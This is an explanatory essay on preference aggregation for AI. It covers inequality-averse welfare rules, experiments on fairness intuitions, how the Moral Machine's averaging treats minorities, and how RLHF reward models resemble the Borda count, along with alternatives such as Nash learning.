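Both sides appeal to what people would accept as fair, and experimenters have tested some of these claims. They usually ask participants to choose outcomes for other people, such as shorter waits or more money. The experiments therefore compare rules for combining amounts of welfare, whereas the p formula combines opinions.

### From total welfare to the worst-off

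Suppose that an option gives group i the welfare uᵢ, a positive number, and that wᵢ is the group's share of the population. One family of rules picks the option with the highest value of

W = [ w₁u₁^(1−α) + w₂u₂^(1−α) + … + wₙuₙ^(1−α) ] / (1 − α).

The parameter α measures inequality aversion. At α = 0, W is average welfare, so the rule picks the option with the largest total. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so W becomes the sum of all wᵢ log uᵢ. This ranks options the same way as the Nash product, which multiplies the groups' utilities together, each raised to the power of that group's weight. John Nash introduced the product in 1950 to model bargaining, where each party's utility is its gain over what it would get without a deal. As α approaches infinity, the rule becomes maximin, which counts only the worst-off group.

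Suppose a city can spend its transport budget in three ways. The table shows how many hours a year each resident would save under each option in three equally large districts, with hours saved used as a measure of welfare.

| Plan | North | Centre | South | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 2 | 192 | 18,000 | 2 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 20 | 140 | 70,000 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 27,000 | 30 |

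Plan A is best by the sum, plan B by the Nash product and plan C by maximin. As α increases, the best plan changes from A to B at about 0.6 and from B to C at about 3.3.

The Nash product has an advantage over the sum when welfare is hard to compare. Measuring North's savings in minutes would multiply all three products by 60 and leave their order unchanged, but it could change the order of the sums. But the order of the products can depend on where zero is set. If the city also counted 100 hours that every resident already saves through earlier projects, A would have the largest product.

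Raising α and raising p can have opposite effects. In the dispute over heating repairs between nine tenants and their landlord, a higher p moves the consensus towards the landlord's opinion, which is the most distant, while a higher α favours the tenants, who are worse off. Experimental evidence that people are averse to inequality therefore does not show that they would want a high p.

### Three groups and three health proposals

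In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked online participants in the United States to advise a local health department. In each scenario, participants had to pick the "best compromise" from three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, lower the cost of a visit or lengthen lives. In one scenario, the first proposal saves one group $51 per visit and the others $1 each, the second saves one group $1 and the others $101 each, and the third saves every group $51. The second proposal has the highest sum, and the third has the highest Nash product.

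Moore and colleagues ran the study with four kinds of visual aid, with 102 participants for each. The table covers the scenarios in which the two rules disagreed, and each row has 216 responses.

| Visual aid | Nash product's choice | Sum's choice | Remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume chart | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both charts | 158 | 24 | 34 |
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 |

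The volume chart showed the Nash product's choice as the largest box, but the Nash product did best with the area chart, which showed the sum's choice as the largest area. The charts therefore probably did not create the preference for the Nash product. They helped people understand the task. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses made without charts chose it, compared with 44 expected from guessing. The participants were a select group, because only 646 of 3,239 candidates had passed a test on reading the charts.

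These answers are strong evidence against adding up dollars or days, but weaker evidence for the Nash product. All outcomes in these scenarios were 1, 51 or 101, and with only those numbers, the proposal with the largest product always does at least as well for the worst-off group as any other. People who cared only about that group, a rule called maximin, could therefore have given the same answers. A second set of scenarios, with outcomes anywhere from 1 to 101, can distinguish the two rules, and Moore and colleagues report a strong preference for the Nash product over maximin.

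Moore and colleagues also compared the Nash product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for gaps between groups. Participants preferred the Nash product whenever the two rules disagreed, but the rules never disagreed when the penalty weight was 0.2 or 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The study therefore cannot show which rule people were following, if either. Moore and colleagues doubt that anyone was multiplying in their head.

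A utilitarian could also have chosen the even split, because the first 50 dollars may matter more than the next 50. If welfare grew with the square root of the savings, 51 dollars for everyone would give a total of 21.4, compared with 21.1 for the uneven proposal. Maximising the Nash product is equivalent to maximising a sum of logarithms, so we cannot tell from choices between amounts of money whether people dislike inequality or think that extra money matters less to those who already have some.

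For the dispute between majorities and minorities, the main limitation is that the groups were always equal in size, so the study tests how people feel about inequality between groups but not how much protection they would give a smaller one. The rules differ sharply on this. Suppose a change would let each member of a minority save 1 dollar instead of 51, while everyone else saved 101 instead of 51. The sum never protects the minority from this change, because the total rises whenever the people who lose are less than half the population. The Nash product protects a minority larger than about 15% of the population, and maximin protects one of any size.

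### How often the rules disagree

Moore and colleagues also applied the sum and the Nash product to existing data. The rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 comparisons (0.7%) based on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom self-driving cars should save. The paper reports a rate of 15% for Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists values for and against an action, but its counts (1,521 disagreements in 98,694 cases) give 1.5%. The parties in those cases are values such as honesty and friendship, not groups of people.

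In scenarios with random outcomes from 1 to 101, the rate was 17%. Moore and colleagues call all these figures rough because they depend heavily on how someone turns the data into utilities. Even the low rates could matter at scale, since 1.5% of a million decisions is 15,000.

### When the minority shrinks

*Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) varied the size of the minority. The study had 405 students in Switzerland choose how to assign tasks within groups of five online workers. The students saw how each worker ranked the options, but the options were replaced with symbols so that the students could not favour an assignment they liked. Some of the students' choices decided what real workers had to do.

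In two of the cases, every worker ranked the same option second, and the majority's favourite was the minority's last choice.

| Option | Two workers against three | One worker against four |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's favourite | 0% | 1% |
| Everyone's second choice | 61% | 29% |
| Majority's favourite | 38% | 70% |

Most students compromised for a minority of two workers, but most did not for a minority of one. The p formula can describe this if the compromise lies halfway between the other two choices. It then favours the compromise for a minority of two when p is above about 1.3, and for a minority of one when p is above about 2.3. The ordinary mean, p = 2, matches the more common answer in both cases. But if everyone who compromised for one worker also did so for two, the students split almost evenly, with 38% acting as if p were below 1.3, 32% as if it were between 1.3 and 2.3, and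 29% as if it were above 2.3.

The students also sided with the majority less often when they knew that its preferred option was somebody's last choice. In another case, three workers preferred option B to option A and two preferred A to B. One worker ranked B last of three options, while nobody ranked A last, and 63% of the students chose A. When Ambuehl and Bernheim removed the third option from both the menu and the rankings, 99% chose B.

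Across all the cases, over 60% of the students behaved as if sparing someone their last choice mattered more than giving someone their first, and fewer than 5% followed pairwise majority voting. Results were similar in samples of 805 Americans and 712 Swedes, who allocated money to charities. *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (Ambühl and Bernheim, 2024), a revised version of the study, also reports that these principles are stable across countries. The students were somewhat less inclined to compromise when they directed donations to political parties. This is a reason for caution in applying the results to moral disputes, which may resemble party politics more than the assignment of tasks.

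### Choosing without knowing your place

Rawls expected people behind a veil of ignorance to protect the worst-off, and Harsanyi expected them to maximise the average. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested these predictions in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three other players, who were really bots, and some players had much better fields than others. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, either helping the most disadvantaged players or collecting as many trees as possible by working in the best fields. Some chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

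Not knowing their field multiplied the odds that people would help the disadvantaged by 9.3 in the first study and by between 2.2 and 4.5 in the next three. The choice also tended to last. In the second study, the researchers offered some participants a new round in which helping the disadvantaged would cost them money. Among those who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66% of the people who had not known their field made the same choice again, compared with 30% of those who had known it.

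Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect to fairness more than to fear of being given a bad field, because mentions of fairness predicted people's choices far better than their attitudes to risk did. Two results complicate this explanation. The veil still had an effect when participants knew that the other players were bots, which cannot be treated unfairly in the ordinary sense. It had no significant effect when the principles were called only "Principle A" and "Principle B", even though charts showed what each would do, so some participants may have been responding to the word "disadvantaged" as much as to the distribution of trees.

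The experiment also offered only the two extremes. Moore and colleagues cite older experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues in which people preferred the highest total to maximin. Weidinger and colleagues describe the findings of Frohlich's group as support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising. The two descriptions are compatible, since people can reject maximin and still want a minimum. In the transport example, a guaranteed minimum of 10 hours would rule out plan A. Plan B has the highest total of the remaining plans, so this rule would pick B, as the Nash product does.

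Reviews of the wider evidence also conflict. Ambuehl and Bernheim write that people in veil-of-ignorance experiments tend to make utilitarian choices, while Weidinger and colleagues write that they tend to give more priority to the worst-off. There is better evidence that people dislike both extremes than that they favour any particular rule between them.

### What popular judgement can settle

Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and people's intuitions is a problem for the theory or for the intuitions. The same question applies to aggregation rules. To count as evidence of what is fair, intuitions should respond to things that matter morally. The students' change of mind about option B passes this test, because it matters morally whether an option is somebody's worst. The effect of the labels in the harvesting game fails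 it, because each principle had the same consequences whatever it was called.

Popular judgement might instead matter because the public has a right to decide. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention the view that elected policymakers should defer to citizens on how to combine preferences. This would make surveys relevant even if the public is mistaken. But citizens also disagree about how to combine preferences, so someone has to choose a rule for combining their views on that question.

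Suppose 100 people choose between the sum, the Nash product and maximin. The sum is the first choice of 45, maximin of 35 and the Nash product of 20, and everyone else ranks the Nash product second. If the rule with the most first choices wins, the group adopts the sum. If the group compares the rules in pairs, the Nash product beats the sum by 55 to 45 and maximin by 65 to 35. Voting on the counting method would raise the same problem, and the regress has no end. Experts face it too, because their votes also have to be counted somehow. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention an informal vote in which 22 voting theorists chose among 18 rules and preferred approval voting, where people mark every option they find acceptable.

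Requiring a rule to select itself does not help much, because more than one rule can pass. If 60 people want majority voting and 40 want to keep a system in which anyone can veto a change, a majority vote would select majority voting, but under the veto system the 40 could block the change. The regress matters less when one option wins under every plausible counting method, but the students' almost even three-way split suggests that people may not agree closely enough about p for that to happen.

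In practice, designers often end the regress by making the choice themselves. In *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, Rigobon (2023) uses a single parameter to move between the sum and maximin, interprets it as aversion to risk behind the veil of ignorance, and suggests that designers can set it according to their own preferences. In *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025) have a "facilitator" fix a similar parameter, ρ, in advance. Their rule sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives each person ρ times the weight of the one before, so ρ = 1 gives the average and values near 0 give almost all the weight to the worst-off.

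Choosing one number is far simpler than choosing among all possible rules, as Adachi and colleagues argue, but the facilitator has already made a large choice by adopting this family. If each district in the transport example counts as one member, plan B wins only when ρ is between about 0.31 and 0.36. In the family based on α, it wins when α is between 0.6 and 3.3.

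## What happens to minorities when an ethical machine averages people's choices?

The best-known system for learning ethics from a population averages people's values, which gives a minority influence in proportion to its size. But a self-driving car has to pick one of two outcomes, and when it bases that choice on the averaged values, a minority can lose far more often than its size would suggest.

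### From 18 million choices to one set of weights

The system's data come from the Moral Machine survey. Each session on the survey's website has 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail, and each dilemma has two outcomes in which different people or animals die. In one dilemma, the car can either hit pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a doctor and a cat, or sacrifice its passengers, including a girl.

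Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to build a system that makes such decisions itself. It works in four steps:

1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a preference vector for each person. This is a list of weights for 23 features of an outcome, such as whether the victims are passengers, whether they are crossing legally and how many children are among them. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the person's score for the outcome.
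3. Average everyone's vectors into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the averaged vector to predict how the population would rank the outcomes, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

The voting rule in the last step does not matter. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the outcome with the highest averaged score wins, or at least ties, under every rule that treats all voters and all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. The Borda count and most other common rules meet these conditions. They agree because the averaged vector describes a population whose members share the same weights and differ only by random noise. Averaging has already removed the disagreements that would lead voting rules to different results, so the important choice of rule is made in step 3.

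In 3,000 test dilemmas, the system's choice matched a Borda count of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. With two outcomes, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the test measures how closely the average follows the majority. A system could score 100% even if a minority lost every dispute.

The individual models are also rough, since the average visitor made only 14 choices and each model has 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 features, even 30 choices per person identified the right winner only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across people. They concede that it may be wrong to use features such as gender and profession to decide who dies. They want to add ethical or legal principles and use the population's verdict only where those principles don't settle the case.

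### How often the minority gets its way

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the averaging step with a simple model. The population consists of a majority and a minority, everyone within a group has the same preference vector, and all vectors have length 1. A dispute arises only when the groups rank two outcomes differently, and the minority "prevails" if the averaged vector ranks them as the minority does.

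The result depends on the angle between the majority's and minority's vectors. Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. Two vectors then disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Since the average vector lies between those of the two groups, the minority wins a share of the disputed pairs equal to the angle from the majority to the average, divided by the angle from the majority to the minority.

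Suppose 70% of people care only about how many lives the car saves, and 30% care only about whether the victims obeyed the law. Their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90° apart. The average, (0.7, 0.3), is 23.2° from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of the disputes. If the minority also cared about lives but wanted fewer saved, its vector could be (−0.87, 0.5), which is 150° from the majority's. The average, (0.44, 0.15), would then be only 18.8° from the majority's vector, and the minority would win about 13% of the disputes. The table gives the results for a 30% minority at several angles.

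| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | All pairs on which the result matches the minority's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 76% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 63% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 47% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 27% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees most, because opposed vectors partly cancel out. When the two vectors are 180° apart, the average is (0.4, 0), which is shorter than the majority's vector but points in the same direction. A machine that only ranks outcomes uses only the direction, so it ranks them as the majority would.

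A utilitarian could defend this result. An outcome's averaged score is 0.7 times the majority's score plus 0.3 times the minority's, so the minority wins a dispute when its scores for the two outcomes differ by more than 7/3 times as much as the majority's do. If scores measured how much people care, a minority that won only 13% of disputes would win the ones that mattered most to it.

In the Moral Machine system, a person's scores vary randomly by a fixed amount, so someone with a longer vector of weights chooses more predictably. Suppose two people give each life a weight of 1, while a third gives a child 4 and an adult 1. If the car can save two children or three adults, the first two people will usually save the adults and the third will almost always save the children. The average weights are 2 for a child and 1 for an adult, so the children win by 4 to 3, and the more predictable person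 outvotes the other two. If all three vectors had length 1, as in Feffer and colleagues' model, the adults would win.

### What happens when people misreport

Under averaging, a minority can also gain by misreporting its values. If the majority is honest, a 30% minority can turn the average by at most 25.4°, by reporting a vector 115.4° from the majority's. A minority whose true vector is 90° from the majority's can therefore raise its share of wins from 26% to 28% by exaggerating its disagreement. A minority at 150° can raise its share from 13% to 17% by understating its disagreement, because less of its vector then cancels out.

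The majority has a much stronger reply. Feffer and colleagues proved that whatever the minority reports, the majority can report a vector that brings the average exactly to the majority's true view. For example, if the minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true one, the majority can report a vector 25.4° off in the opposite direction. Neither group can then do better by changing its report, which makes this a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. In every such equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute.

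An equilibrium exists only if the angle is below about 155° for a 30% minority, or about 125° for a 45% minority. Above these limits, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

These results probably have little bearing on the existing Moral Machine data. The Moral Machine's creators set up the website to study how people make such decisions, so visitors' answers did not affect how any car behaved. People who knew that cars would follow the average would have a reason to misreport, but they would also need to know roughly where the average lay and how large the groups were. Taking the median of each weight would remove that incentive, but in this model the majority would then win every dispute even if everyone were honest.

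### Picking one person at random

Random dictatorship avoids both problems. A designer draws one person at random and applies that person's preferences to everybody. A 30% minority then has a 30% chance of deciding. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and in that case an honest report gets them what they want.

Feffer and colleagues list several earlier objections to random dictatorship. The method leaves too much to chance, ignores everyone except the person drawn and seems unsuitable for major social decisions. It also cannot find compromises. If two groups have opposite favourites but both rank a third option a close second, a random dictator will never choose that option.

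How often the draw takes place also matters. A single draw for all cars would treat similar accidents alike, but the minority would get either everything or nothing, and a cruel person's views would have a small chance of governing every car. A new draw for each accident would settle about 30% of disputes the minority's way over time, but two pedestrians in identical situations could be treated differently because the car drew different people.

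### Averages that give minorities their share

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, get proportional results without a lottery by using the angular mean, the vector with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's vectors. With two groups, the angle between the majority's vector and the angular mean is 30% of the angle between the groups when the minority is 30% of people. If the groups' vectors are 150° apart, the angular mean is 45° from the majority's, so the minority wins exactly 30% of disputes instead of 13%.

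To give a minority proportional influence over decisions, the angular mean has to be dissent-sensitive. When the two groups' values are 150° apart, an ordinary average would reach the same point as the angular mean only if the minority made up 42% of the population. At 90°, the minority would need to make up only 34%. A rule that does this must therefore give the minority more than proportional influence over values, and the extra influence grows with disagreement.

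Baharav and colleagues proved, under the same assumption about directions, that with any number of groups, each group agrees with the resulting ranking on a share of pairs at least as large as its share of the population. This is a weaker standard than Feffer and colleagues' because it includes pairs on which everyone agrees. The last column of the table shows that the ordinary mean already meets it for a 30% minority at 90°, but not at 150°.

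The angular mean behaves strangely when groups have exactly opposite preferences. Suppose that 70% of people always want to save the younger victims, 30% always want to save the older ones, and neither group cares about anything else. The angular mean then lies 54° from the majority's vector, so it must give weight to some feature that nobody cares about, such as the number of dogs. That feature would get a weight of 0.81, compared with 0.59 for youth. The minority would get its way in 30% of cases, but only because the number of dogs would sometimes override age, effectively at random.

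Another way to share out decisions is to keep the models separate and let them vote on each case. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, trained one model for each of 197 countries on Moral Machine data and had the models vote in 100 rounds. They also trained a single model on 100 responses from every country. In 84% of rounds, it chose the option with the most votes, so countries with equal shares of the training data still had unequal shares of the decisions. Five rules designed to spread wins proportionally left the countries more equally satisfied. However, such rules cannot be strategyproof, and Chandak and colleagues warn against using their results to automate moral reasoning.

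### Does it matter on real data?

Chandak and colleagues chose options on which countries disagreed, because countries usually have very similar preferences on randomly chosen options. Baharav and colleagues found that the preference vectors of 137 countries in the Moral Machine data are 21° apart on average and at most 54° apart. The ordinary and angular means of these vectors differ by 0.03°.

Country models hide disagreement within countries, but the two means also nearly coincide when individual people are averaged instead. In a kidney allocation study with 404 participants, their vectors were 57° apart on average and up to 147°, yet the two means differed by only 1.2°. Averaging seems to do little harm when people disagree in many different directions. It becomes dangerous when they split into opposed camps, which these data sets mostly lack.

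To create more opposition, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features on which participants differed most. On the kidney data, the ordinary mean then failed their test and the angular mean passed. But the test treated each participant as a separate group and required the ranking to agree with each one on only 1/404 of pairs, or 0.25%, so a method can pass even if someone loses almost every time. Under the angular mean, the participant who fared worst agreed with the ranking on about 0.8% of pairs, compared with less than 0.1% under the ordinary mean. A voting rule that reduces people's weight as they get their way raised the lowest agreement to about 19%.

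Language models can remove disagreement without any explicit averaging. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several models, since superseded, 14 choices between two patients that people had faced in an earlier study. Among people's answers, 17.3% differed from the most common one, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for the models. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they could. Training on a small number of human decisions made them express more indecision, though still not in the way people do.

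The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, and one person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. But if hospitals everywhere used the same model, its consistency would matter more than any one doctor's. Its choices may also differ from the majority's. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, tended to choose patients with fewer dependants, whereas most people preferred those with more.

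### Should minorities win their share of moral disputes?

Suppose 30% of people think cars should save men before women. A proportional machine would follow their view in 30% of the disputed cases, and women would die because of a view that most people reject. If one side of a moral dispute is wrong, giving each side a proportional share of the decisions guarantees that some will be wrong.

Taking turns also works best when the people who lose one decision benefit from a later one. Friends who disagree about films can alternate, but voters in the Moral Machine are usually deciding what happens to strangers, and a pedestrian hit by the car gains nothing from the next decision. Counting wins also treats all disputes as equally important, so a minority could get its full 30% of wins from trivial cases and lose every serious one.

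The case for proportional wins is stronger when the minority's own interests are at stake. For example, when a charity repeatedly decides which neighbourhoods receive donated food, a group that always loses receives no food. For decisions about who dies in an accident, it seems better to ask whether the minority has noticed something that the majority missed. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better mechanism can reconcile conflicting values, and suggest adding channels for debate.

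### When context overrides a unanimous preference

Another difficulty is that people judge simplified dilemmas, while machines act in situations with details the dilemmas left out. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose a framework in which several ethical theories score each action, and each theory is weighted by how many people support it. To account for the missing details, the machine lowers a theory's weight for an action if circumstances make the theory's score for that action unreliable. Szabo and Modgil prove that this adjustment can lead a machine to choose an action that every theory ranks lower than an alternative.

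In one example, a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. One theory, act utilitarianism, ranks actions by their consequences. A second uses rules where it has them and consequences otherwise. Both rank the left room higher. The robot has little computing power, so its predictions of consequences are unreliable, but the second theory's score for the right room comes from a simple rule about saving lives.

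| | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Theory with rules | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The two theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. For the left room, the theories are equally unreliable, so their relative weights stay the same. For the right room, only act utilitarianism is unreliable, so most of its weight passes to the other theory. The right room ends up ranked first, although both theories rank the left room higher.

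Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose one university department admits 80% of women and 70% of men, and another admits 30% of women and 20% of men. If 90 of 100 men apply to the first, 90 of 100 women apply to the second, and the rest apply to the other department, the university admits 65 men and 35 women. Women do better in both departments, but most apply to the one that is harder to get into. The robot similarly judges the left room mainly by the theory that gives low scores and the right room mainly by the theory that gives high ones.

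They do not regard the reversal as a defect, since context can be a good reason to trust one theory less. But in this example the adjustment does not address the robot's main doubt, which concerns its predictions about the insulin. The left room's total is 2.2 with or without the adjustment, because both theories lose the same proportion of their weight. The right room wins only because its total rises from 1.2 to 2.61. Lowering the left room's scores to reflect the doubtful predictions would fix this directly. If the robot then used the same weights for both rooms, it could choose the right room only if at least one theory no longer scored the left room higher.

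## Whose preferences win when language models are trained on pooled feedback?

The Moral Machine system averages people's values in an explicit step. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually take no such step, but their training still turns many people's choices into one set of scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions, the measures of error that training reduces, as implicit aggregation rules. The usual loss function for language models works like a Borda count. The answer that most people like best can lose under this rule, as can an answer that a minority badly needs.

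### From paired answers to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that can already answer questions and continues in three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

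The reward model normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards a and b, the predicted chance that someone picks A over B is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). This chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and 73% when a is 1 higher than b. Each answer has a single reward for the whole population, so the formula treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's inconsistency.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. The best-fitting gap between the rewards is 0.41, which reproduces the split exactly. The minority loses out only in step 3. Without the penalty, the model earns the highest average reward by always giving answer A. With the penalty, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that began by giving both answers equally often would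 then give A 60% of the time at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 0.1.

The model matches the population at λ = 1 only if it started out giving both answers equally often. A model that had originally given A 90% of the time would end up giving it 93% of the time. How often the trained model gives the minority's answer therefore depends on the original model and on a penalty that developers usually set to prevent overfitting.

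Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that without the penalty, even the slightest majority gets its answer every time. So with two answers, RLHF can behave just like the median.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

With three or more answers, RLHF no longer simply follows the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count when people's choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything the model does not receive as input, such as who is choosing. An answer's Borda count here is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair.

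At the best fit, a small change in an answer's reward no longer reduces the error. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this happens when the answer's predicted win rates against all the others add up to the same total as its observed win rates. A higher reward raises all of an answer's predicted win rates, so an answer with a larger observed total must have a higher reward. The order of the rewards therefore depends only on these totals, regardless of which opponents the wins came from.

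Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. The table shows how many people prefer each row's colour to each column's.

| | Over red | Over green | Over blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
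| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Three out of five people rank blue first, so it would win a vote against either of the other colours, but red gets the highest reward. No set of three rewards can reproduce all three win rates, and the best fit is 18 percentage points off for each pair. It predicts that people prefer red to blue 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. After RLHF the model answered "red" almost every time. When they left green out of the data, it answered "blue" almost every time. So whoever decides which answers people compare can change which answer wins without changing anyone's opinion.

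The blue supporters could also win by lying. If two of them claimed to prefer green to red, red's total would fall to 5 and blue's would stay at 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people who rate a model's answers have the same incentive to misreport, which is well known from elections by Borda count.

Red is a defensible choice, since it is nobody's last choice and blue is the last choice of two people. Most of the Swiss students who assigned tasks in Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment also tried to spare people their last choice. But RLHF does not reliably find compromises. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example in which one option is best in two cases out of three and worst in the third, while a compromise comes second in all three. The first option wins the Borda count by 4 points to 3, even if the compromise is almost as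 good in those two cases and far better in the third.

It can also select an option that no familiar principle supports. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the following utilities in one of their proofs.

| Answer | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
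| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

Most people prefer answer A to each of the others, and A also has by far the highest average utility. C is best for the worst-off, so maximin would select it. RLHF would give the highest reward to B, which wins the most comparisons because 90% of people slightly prefer it to C. The default training method is therefore neither plainly majoritarian nor plainly protective of minorities, and which of these it resembles depends on what other answers are in the data.

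### What comparisons leave out

Like yes-or-no votes, choices between two answers reveal little about how much the result matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users are low-income and gain 10 units of welfare each from the information, while each of the others loses 1 unit because it distracts them. Including the information would raise average welfare by 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons would favour leaving it out, so training would remove it.

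More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Suppose half of a population gains 3 units of welfare from an answer and half loses 1. In a second population, half gains 1 unit and half loses 3. Both populations split evenly when asked whether they want the answer, although it raises average welfare in the first and lowers it in the second.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how far this can lower average welfare. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. In their theory, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. At β = 5, for example, a person picks the preferred answer 62% of the time if the utility gap is 0.1 and 99% of the time if it is 1. Choices therefore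 carry some information about how strong a preference is, but the chance of picking the preferred answer does not rise in proportion to the gap.

A small group with a lot at stake can therefore go undetected in pooled comparisons. Suppose that β = 5 and that 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from one answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from that answer and 0.02 from each of the others. Comparisons between any two answers then split 50 to 50, even though the minority's answer has 2.5 times the average utility of any other.

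With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, never does worse than this. For RLHF without a penalty, the worst case at β = 5 lies somewhere above 2.53 and no higher than 6.42. If the model also has to stay close to its original version, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The reward model fits best the pairs that people compare most often, and the limit may force the language model to choose between answers that people rarely compared.

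These bounds concern average welfare in the worst case, so a method with low distortion may still serve a minority badly. Gölz and colleagues also show why better data would not be enough. If each user made several comparisons, an elaborate method might detect the 4.8% from patterns in their choices. But to do better than the bound, it would have to sometimes favour an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer.

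The problem can arise even when people agree. Zhao and colleagues proved that unlimited, error-free comparisons based on a single standard of quality can still leave a model far from the best it could be, because the model must use the same strategy for many questions it cannot tell apart. They conclude that developers need people to score answers as well as compare them. Scores would show how strongly people prefer one answer to another, but they would also bring back the incentive to exaggerate that affects the mean and every higher p.

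### Alternatives, and what they need to know about groups

Several methods replace the Borda count with a more deliberately chosen rule. The table shows each method's goal and what developers must know about the people who gave feedback to use it.

| Method | Aim | Knowledge of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | A mix of answers that no other mix beats in majority comparisons | None |
| MaxMin-RLHF | The highest reward for the worst-served group | Inferred from people's choices |
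| Group-robust training | The smallest error for the group with the largest error | Known during training |
| Population-proportional training | Answers that appear about as often as people rank them first | Size of groups only, estimated from comparisons |
| Groupwise learning | A good average result within every listed group | Known during training and use |

**Nash learning.** This method trains a model so that no rival model's answers would beat its own in head-to-head comparisons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that it reproduces a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the rule always picks it, so the five people get blue whether or not green is an option. When majorities form a cycle, the rule mixes answers. In a test of this case, the trained model gave each of three colours about a third of the time, while a model trained with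 RLHF settled on one arbitrarily. Nash learning removes the oddities of the Borda count by following majorities more strictly, so a 40% minority facing a single opposing bloc gets nothing.

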